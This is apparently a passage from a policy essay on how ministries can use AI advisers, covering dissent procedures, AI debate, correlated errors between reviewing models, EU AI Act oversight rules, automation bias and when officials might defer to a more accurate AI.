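An experiment on AI-assisted writing gives some support for examining assumptions first. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing along with its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the work feel harder. But participants thought it was more helpful to imagine what would happen if a step in the plan changed. A ministry that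 chose its procedure by staff preference might therefore pick the less effective one.

Research on human groups explains why the office should look for a real doubter first. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared groups with a sincere dissenter to groups in which someone was assigned to disagree. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of three versions of the devil's advocate, including one in which the group knew that the advocate believed what she was arguing. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mainly led people to think of more reasons for their original view.

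*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a similar result for 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. Groups of three tended to look for information that supported the option they already favoured. Having members who really preferred different options reduced this tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did, partly because it made the groups less confident.

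A dissenter can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. Each member had only some of the facts, so nobody could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members all favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed did better, even when no member had started with the right answer, because they had a reason to compare what they knew.

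In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. A colleague who believes closure is a mistake will answer the minister's reply and raise a new point, whereas an appointed critic can stop once she has done her job. Nemeth considers a long memo against one's own decision closer to real dissent than role-play is, which is a reason to require a written case.

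An assigned critic may still help when a group's members already disagree. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey, 2008) examined whether groups kept putting money into a losing option. Groups did so less when their members had started with different preferences and one member also acted as devil's advocate. A ministry that has already spent heavily on a failing rail project could bring together officials who initially disagreed about it and assign one of them to argue against the group.

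### Dissent units in intelligence services

Israel's military intelligence set up a permanent devil's advocate office after failing to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of its research division, describes the office in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its officers write papers that argue against prevailing assessments and send them directly to the head of military intelligence and other decision-makers. The office employs experienced people whom the analysts respect, so its criticism is hard to dismiss as a formality.

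Israel had such an office when it suffered another surprise attack on 7 October 2023. That failure shows that an organisation can guarantee dissenters access to its leaders and still be badly wrong, though it cannot show how many mistakes the office prevented in the previous fifty years.

The United States took up the idea after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the CIA created a "Red Cell" to write deliberately unconventional analyses. In 2011, when CIA analysts thought they had found Osama bin Laden in a house in Pakistan, a separate American team re-examined the evidence. Some members of that team put the probability that he was there as low as 40%, well below the estimates of the analysts who had built the case. President Obama ordered the raid anyway, and bin Laden was there.

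The review was useful even though the decision stayed the same. The president learned from it that he might be acting on a probability of 40%, and he could judge whether a raid was worth the risk at that figure. A ministry that counted only the recommendations its dissenters overturned would miss this benefit.

### Language models as critics

A language model can write a case against closing the railway in seconds and, unlike an official, has no promotion to lose by contradicting a minister. But a model told to object resembles an assigned devil's advocate, because it objects whether or not the recommendation is wrong.

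An AI critic may still make dissent easier for people. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested a language model as devil's advocate in group discussions that included junior members. One junior member felt less isolated and said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Others doubted that the model was worth the effort if the decision came out the same. In Nemeth's account of human groups, one challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to say what they think, even if the challenge is mistaken. An analyst who has kept quiet about the repairs might likewise mention them once the AI critic has questioned the passenger figures.

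Two models can also argue opposite sides before a human judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Debate can therefore help people judge a subject that the debaters know better, but each of these questions had a correct answer in the text.

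*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman and colleagues, is closer to politics. People with mainstream views and sceptics judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after consulting one. Sceptics benefited too, though less than people with mainstream views.

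A debate about the railway would be partly about values, so it would have no single correct answer. The judge also learns only what the debaters mention. If neither model mentions that repairs shut the line, the minister may make an omission error even after a lively, balanced debate.

Another design uses one model to propose and a second to check. Okumura suggests this because models readily gave causal warnings when asked in a follow-up question, but rarely included them in practical advice. He did not test such a pair.

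### Why a second model is weaker than it looks

Suppose an AI adviser's memos contain 100 errors, and a reviewer misses 20 of them. A second reviewer who also misses 20% of errors would leave only 4 of those 20 if the two reviewers' misses were independent, meaning that the errors the first one missed were no harder than the others for the second to catch.

Two language models that learned from similar text will often miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is:

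both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With *p* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, the probability that both reviewers miss an error is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. Out of 100 errors, the second reviewer catches only 8 of the 20 that the first one missed, instead of the 16 expected if their misses were uncorrelated.

| Second reviewer | Errors it would miss alone | Correlation with the first | Errors both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
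| Equally good, independent | 20 of 100 | 0 | 4 |
| Equally good, similar mistakes | 20 of 100 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Equally good, identical mistakes | 20 of 100 | 1 | 20 |
| Half as careful, independent | 40 of 100 | 0 | 8 |

The last row matters most to a ministry. A rail analyst who misses twice as many errors as the second model is still a more useful reviewer than the model if she makes different mistakes. She may also know things that aren't in any document, such as why passengers avoid the line in winter.

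The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. A ministry could estimate its own figure by planting 100 errors in practice memos and counting how many both reviewers missed. It could probably lower the correlation by choosing a second model from another company, giving that model the original files and hiding the first model's answer. If both models work only from a memo that leaves out the repairs, neither is likely to detect the omission, however different the models are.

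Another advantage of hiding the first answer is that a minister has more reason to investigate when a second model reaches the opposite conclusion on its own than when it was told to disagree.

### Ritual, delay and rejecting good advice

Any required objection can become a ritual. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, says a devil's advocate gains little by challenging the dominant view vigorously, so the exercise can become "a mere formality". It recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge instead. In a ministry, a required objection would probably turn into a standard paragraph about "implementation risks" at the end of every memo. AI makes this easier because staff can use it to produce the paragraph without reading the recommendation.

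Models can fall into a similar pattern. In an early test, Liu and Gao had a model look for security flaws in 30 pairs of programs, each consisting of a flawed version and a repaired one. Without a checklist, it judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs. When it had to work through a checklist of possible problems, it got only 5 or 6 pairs right, because it declared more programs safe once it had finished the list. A ministry could plant errors to test whether its written objections have the same weakness.

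A critic whose job is to object will also object to sound recommendations, and a fluent objection may persuade the minister to reject one. When Liu and Gao asked the model to revisit its verdicts, it changed seven, and five of those changes turned a correct verdict on a repaired program into a false alarm. If the adviser is accurate, most of the recommendations the critic challenges will be sound. Asking critics whether they believe their own objection gives the minister some protection, because it makes "I looked hard and found nothing serious" an acceptable answer.

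Delay matters most in a crisis, when a two-page objection may arrive after the decision. The minister could instead write one line about her own view before opening the AI's answer, and ask one colleague what would make the recommendation wrong. The 30-second wait in Buçinca's experiment suggests that even a short pause may help, though choosing an ingredient is much simpler than deciding whether to close a border. If she has to act at once, her office can write the case against the decision afterwards and set a date to reconsider it. This works for decisions that can be reversed, such as a temporary border closure, but not for a missile launch.

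Requiring both procedures for every decision would probably waste time. Ghosh and colleagues found that combining two exercises might be no better than using one and could be worse. The decide-first note takes little effort once the minister has read the evidence, so it suits decisions she would study anyway. The written dissenting case takes hours of someone else's time and is easier to justify for a decision that is hard to reverse, such as selling the land under the railway.

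## Rules on human oversight, and the case for deferring to a better adviser

Ministries can adopt these procedures voluntarily, but the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes human oversight compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems. Its oversight rule explicitly mentions automation bias.

### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides duties between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. A ministry that buys a system is a deployer, because the Act's definition includes public authorities (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

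The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, especially if it gives information or recommendations for human decisions
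- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Providers can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. The deployer's own main duty, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, is to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior official whose career would suffer if she contradicted the AI arguably lacks that authority.

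Making people aware of automation bias, as the Act requires, is easier than protecting them from it. In Skitka's flight task, students who learned about the bias followed fewer false instructions but missed just as many unannounced events. The doctors in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could warn users about the bias without checking whether they then notice more errors.

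The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, with exceptions for police and border work. Separate checks may matter because Skitka's pairs of students sharing one task made as many errors as students working alone.

### The new dates

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law adopted in July, amended the Act to delay them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance harder than expected. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists individually, such as deciding who qualifies for a public benefit, and from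 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that covers ordinary chatbots. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support its development. The final version is stronger than Marsh expected in April 2026, when he feared that the Omnibus would shift this responsibility entirely from organisations to governments. Still, a ministry could probably comply by offering a course, even if its officials got no better at spotting bad advice.

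### Does a minister's chatbot count as high-risk?

Giving policy advice does not appear to make a chatbot high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's class depends on the purpose its provider intends. Outside regulated products, a system is high-risk only if that purpose matches an entry on a fixed list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, public benefits, policing and migration.

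The area that sounds closest to a minister's work is "administration of justice and democratic processes". But its entries cover courts, the settlement of disputes, and systems meant to influence elections or referendums. A chatbot that advises a member of parliament on a housing bill does none of these things. The table applies the draft's criteria to some examples:

| What the AI does | Probably high-risk? |
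| --- | --- |
| Suggests to a judge how earlier rulings apply to a case | Yes |
| Searches rulings by keyword for a judge | No |
| Assesses whether a family qualifies for an essential benefit | Yes |
| Advises a minister to abolish that benefit | No |
| Advises a minister to close a railway line | No |

Once the duties apply, families will have some protection from an AI that misjudges their benefit claim, but Article 14 will not protect them from one that persuades a minister to end the benefit for everyone. The rules would probably cover the Dutch childcare benefits model today, but they would not cover a chatbot that recommended the harsh laws behind the scandal.

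A general-purpose chatbot could also become high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not clearly exclude high-risk uses, because the draft treats those uses as part of its purpose. A ministry's chatbot might be high-risk because someone could use it to screen job applicants, even if the ministry only asks it about railways. Providers can avoid this by consistently excluding high-risk uses in their terms, manuals and advertising. A ministry that changes a chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one can become subject to the provider's duties.

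A listed use stays on the list even if a person must approve every answer, because the European Commission treats oversight as a duty that follows from the classification. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a dedicated adviser for a war cabinet. The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the final guidelines were due by the end of 2026.

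### Guidance for officials

Because the Act mostly doesn't regulate policy advice, officials depend on their own governments' guidance. Marsh reviewed British, German and Swiss documents and found that they call for oversight in general terms. The British government's *AI Playbook*, for example, requires "meaningful human control at the right stages" and directs officials to review and validate what an AI produces.

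*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) offers more detailed advice for policymakers. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under these principles, officials should stay able to work without the model, check its output against original sources, and name a person responsible for each decision. They should also look for groups and views the model has left out, and disclose more about its use when it has shaped the substance of a policy than when it has only polished the language.

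| Guidance | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British playbook | Officials review and validate the output | How a reviewer can tell what the AI contributed |
| German federal guidelines | Traceable results and human oversight | Which steps may use AI, since each authority decides |
| Swiss competence network for AI | Officials can justify at any time a decision based on AI results | What counts as a good enough justification |
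| Fourie and colleagues | Officials check sources and name someone responsible | How to recognise an accurate but one-sided answer |

Fourie and colleagues discuss errors, bias, privacy, loss of skill and dependency, but not automation bias. Checking original sources, as they advise, would expose an invented statistic. It would help less with the replies in AlgorithmWatch's tests, which varied depending on which politician was asking and may not have contained any false statements.

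They also apply their transparency principle to their own paper, disclosing that a language model helped to collect and combine sources, criticised parts of the text and wrote the first draft of a summary table. This tells readers much more than an "AI-assisted" label would, but it doesn't show which sources or arguments the model left out, and a ministry's disclosure would have the same gap.

AlgorithmWatch's main complaint is that such guidance treats oversight as "a principle to affirm rather than a practice to specify". An official who skims a memo and approves it is technically "in the loop". Marsh also asks what readers are supposed to do with a label saying AI was involved, and whether keeping records changes anyone's behaviour or only creates paperwork.

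Marsh's tentative alternative is for officials to treat each answer as a first draft that reflects choices they did not make, and to show how they challenged or accepted those choices. To avoid the same vagueness, a ministry would have to specify what officials must write down. For the railway memo, this could be the prompt, the source checked for each important figure, and any consideration the official added or removed. A senior colleague could then compare a few memos with their sources each month.

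### Green's case against oversight rules

More detailed instructions would not help if people cannot follow them. Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that they assume people can detect and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although experiments suggest that people mostly cannot. In an experiment, Green and Yiling Chen found that people could not reliably judge the accuracy of a risk score.

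Green argues that human oversight policies can do more harm than good. The promise of human review makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, so a government may adopt one it could not otherwise defend. When the algorithm causes harm, blame can fall on the official who approved the result instead of the agency that bought the algorithm or the company that built it.

Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public could then review this justification. For example, a ministry that wanted an AI adviser could plant errors in practice memos, publish the share that its officials caught, and let parliament decide whether that was good enough.

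Testing users once before adoption may not be enough. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that in his own research, systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, those people were less able to detect even obvious errors. He warns that oversight can become "procedural theater" and recommends testing users again after repeated exposure. A second test might show, for example, that an official who caught eight of ten planted errors in January catches only four in December.

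### Do overseers correct a biased AI?

Experiments on hiring support Green's pessimism. In the European Union and University of Washington studies, people did little to correct an unfair AI's recommendations. Green and Chen's participants applied risk scores unevenly to Black and white defendants, so human involvement may even add bias.

Human overseers can miss an AI's bias partly because each sees too few cases. Suppose an AI shortlists 50% of white applicants and 40% of equally qualified Black applicants. A manager who reviews ten of each would expect about five and four to be shortlisted, a gap that could easily be chance. An office that reviewed a thousand of each would see about 500 and 400, a gap very unlikely to be chance. Having someone analyse all of the AI's recommendations together would therefore achieve more than telling managers to watch for bias.

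Policy advice is harder to analyse in this way because a ministry rarely asks the same question many times. But it could ask the adviser several versions of one question, changing only the group or region affected.

### What overseers still contribute

Green's evidence is stronger against relying on human oversight than against allowing it. The Dane County commissioners made fewer errors than they would have by always following the risk assessment. A tenth of the judges studied by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang improved on the algorithm when they overrode it, and the American child protection workers made better choices about which families to investigate when they combined a score with their own inquiries. Even an inattentive official might catch an obvious AI error, such as a recommendation to close a line that closed years ago.

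Oversight also gives people someone to hold responsible. Villagers who lose their railway can demand a minister's reasons and vote against her government, but they can't vote out a chatbot. Fourie and colleagues add that this accountability is possible only when officials control how they use the tool and check its output. Otherwise, the person named as responsible becomes the scapegoat that Green warns about.

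Jovchevski and colleagues point out that people become less willing to disagree with a system if they have to justify every departure from it. They cite NarxCare, an American prescribing system that puts doctors under pressure to follow its recommendations because those who don't risk being flagged as "overprescribers". A ministry that requires a written reason only for overriding its AI adviser may therefore increase automation bias. It would do better to require a reason for following the advice as well.

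### The strongest case for deference

All of this assumes that officials should overrule the AI more often. If the AI is more accurate than they are, overruling it can cost money or lead to deaths.

Suppose a minister has to decide 100 times whether to evacuate a town before a possible flood. She would be right 80 times on her own, and her AI adviser is right 95 times. If their mistakes are unrelated, the results are as follows:

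| | Number of decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Both right | 76 |
| Only the AI right | 19 |
| Only the minister right | 4 |
| Both wrong | 1 |

The minister and the AI disagree 23 times, and the AI is right in 19 of those cases. If the minister insists on her own view each time to preserve her independence, she prevents 4 errors and causes 19. As a result, 15 more towns get the wrong decision, and some residents might drown. The net loss is 15, the difference between 95 and 80, however much their mistakes overlap.

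A defender of oversight can reply that she should override the AI only in the four cases where she is right, but she would have to recognise those cases. In the example of the 100 questions, the critical official lost more by rejecting correct answers than he gained by catching errors. Most of the judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues had the same problem.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task that people cannot check in a reasonable amount of time. In such cases, human intervention might even be undesirable.

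The argument for deferring to a better adviser depends on knowing how accurate both the minister and the AI are. This can be measured for frequent events such as floods, but no ministry has a record of many comparable railway closures that shows what would have happened had the lines stayed open. An AI's success at forecasting passenger numbers or passing exams is some evidence that it would give good advice on closures, but much weaker evidence than such a record would be.

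### Weak and strong automation bias

Even when deferring to an AI adviser leads to better decisions on average, an official may have no excuse for ignoring a particular piece of evidence. She could be faulted for never consulting the evidence, which Jovchevski and colleagues call weak bias, or for following the AI despite having considered it, which they call strong bias.

An experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system, has been used to illustrate weak bias. In simple cases, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

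Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias in important decisions as negligence. The case for deference does little to excuse it when checking is quick. If the memo about the repairs takes ten minutes to read and the closure will affect a village for decades, the memo is worth reading even if the adviser is very accurate. Failing to check is easier to excuse when time is short, as when a minister has five minutes to order an evacuation.

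They cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues as evidence of strong bias. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of the 560 estimates they made with an AI's help, the experts adopted its recommendation over their own earlier assessment. Switching improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

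Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong bias is also a moral failure. People keep a human in charge of grave decisions so that someone considers the reasons that apply to each case. If a minister says that the memo was convincing but the AI is usually right, she gives the villagers a reason to trust her adviser without explaining why the memo was wrong about their railway.

An adviser's record can still be a good reason to defer to it. If the ministry had tracked 50 similar disagreements and the AI had been right in 45 of them, the minister would have real evidence that the memo might be mistaken. She could reasonably follow the AI if it had read about the repairs and shown that passenger numbers were already falling before the line shut. But if it had never seen the memo, its general record would be of little use, because she would know it lacked an important fact.

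Jovchevski and colleagues go further and suggest that an error is morally more troubling when a human causes it by deferring to a machine than when a machine with openly delegated authority makes it. The human's presence is supposed to show respect for the people affected, and rubber-stamping defeats that purpose. But they compare errors that do equal harm, so their argument gives flood victims no reason to prefer a conscientious minister who makes 20 mistakes to an AI that makes five.

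They also propose two ways to make people think before deferring, when time allows. "Reflection Machines" prompt users to think critically about a decision, and "defeaters" warn them that a particular output may be unreliable. A defeater for the railway advice could warn users that the passenger data include four months with no trains. That would help more than a general warning about automation bias, but only if the system or its designers had anticipated this kind of error.

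### Who gave the adviser its authority?

Accuracy does not give an adviser the right to govern. Voters choose ministers partly for their values and can remove them, which they cannot do with a language model. Even a perfect forecast of the effects of closing a railway would not settle whether taxpayers should pay to keep it running.

Elected governments already defer to unelected experts. A finance minister may leave interest rates to a central bank, and a health minister may accept a medicines regulator's judgment without reading the trials. Legislators can make such arrangements legitimate by defining the experts' task in law and keeping the power to change it. They could in principle do the same for an AI that decides, say, when to issue flood warnings.

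A minister who privately follows a chatbot has no mandate from parliament to do so. The chatbot's provider may also change it without her knowledge. Fourie and colleagues warn that policymakers can come to depend on tools whose terms change without notice and on systems they do not control. A central bank governor, by contrast, can at least answer a committee's questions about why the bank's forecasts changed.

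### One mistake in twenty offices

A more accurate adviser can also make the worst outcome more likely. Suppose 20 regional health authorities each decide whether to order extra vaccine. If each has a 20% chance of deciding wrongly, independently of the others, about four will be wrong on average, and it is almost impossible that all 20 will be. Now suppose they all follow the same AI, which is wrong 5% of the time and gives them all the same answer. The average falls to one wrong decision, but there is a 5% chance that all 20 authorities are wrong.

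How much this matters depends on whether the authorities can help one another. If four of the 20 run short of vaccine, the other 16 may be able to share theirs, but if all 20 run short, none has any to spare. For decisions with separate effects, such as where to build a footbridge, the lower average may matter more.

Marsh notes that people who review only their own AI use cannot see this risk, so a government would have to compare answers across offices to detect it. It could also have some offices use a different adviser or rely on their own analysts. Those offices would probably make more mistakes, but the offices would not all fail together.

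### When advice turns into governing

Forecasting how many people will use a railway is a task done for a ministry, but deciding how much their access to work is worth is part of governing.

An AI policy adviser can go from advising to deciding without any formal transfer of power. If a minister signs every recommendation it makes, the AI in effect runs her department, even though she keeps the legal right to refuse. An oversight rule that requires only her signature would not reveal this.
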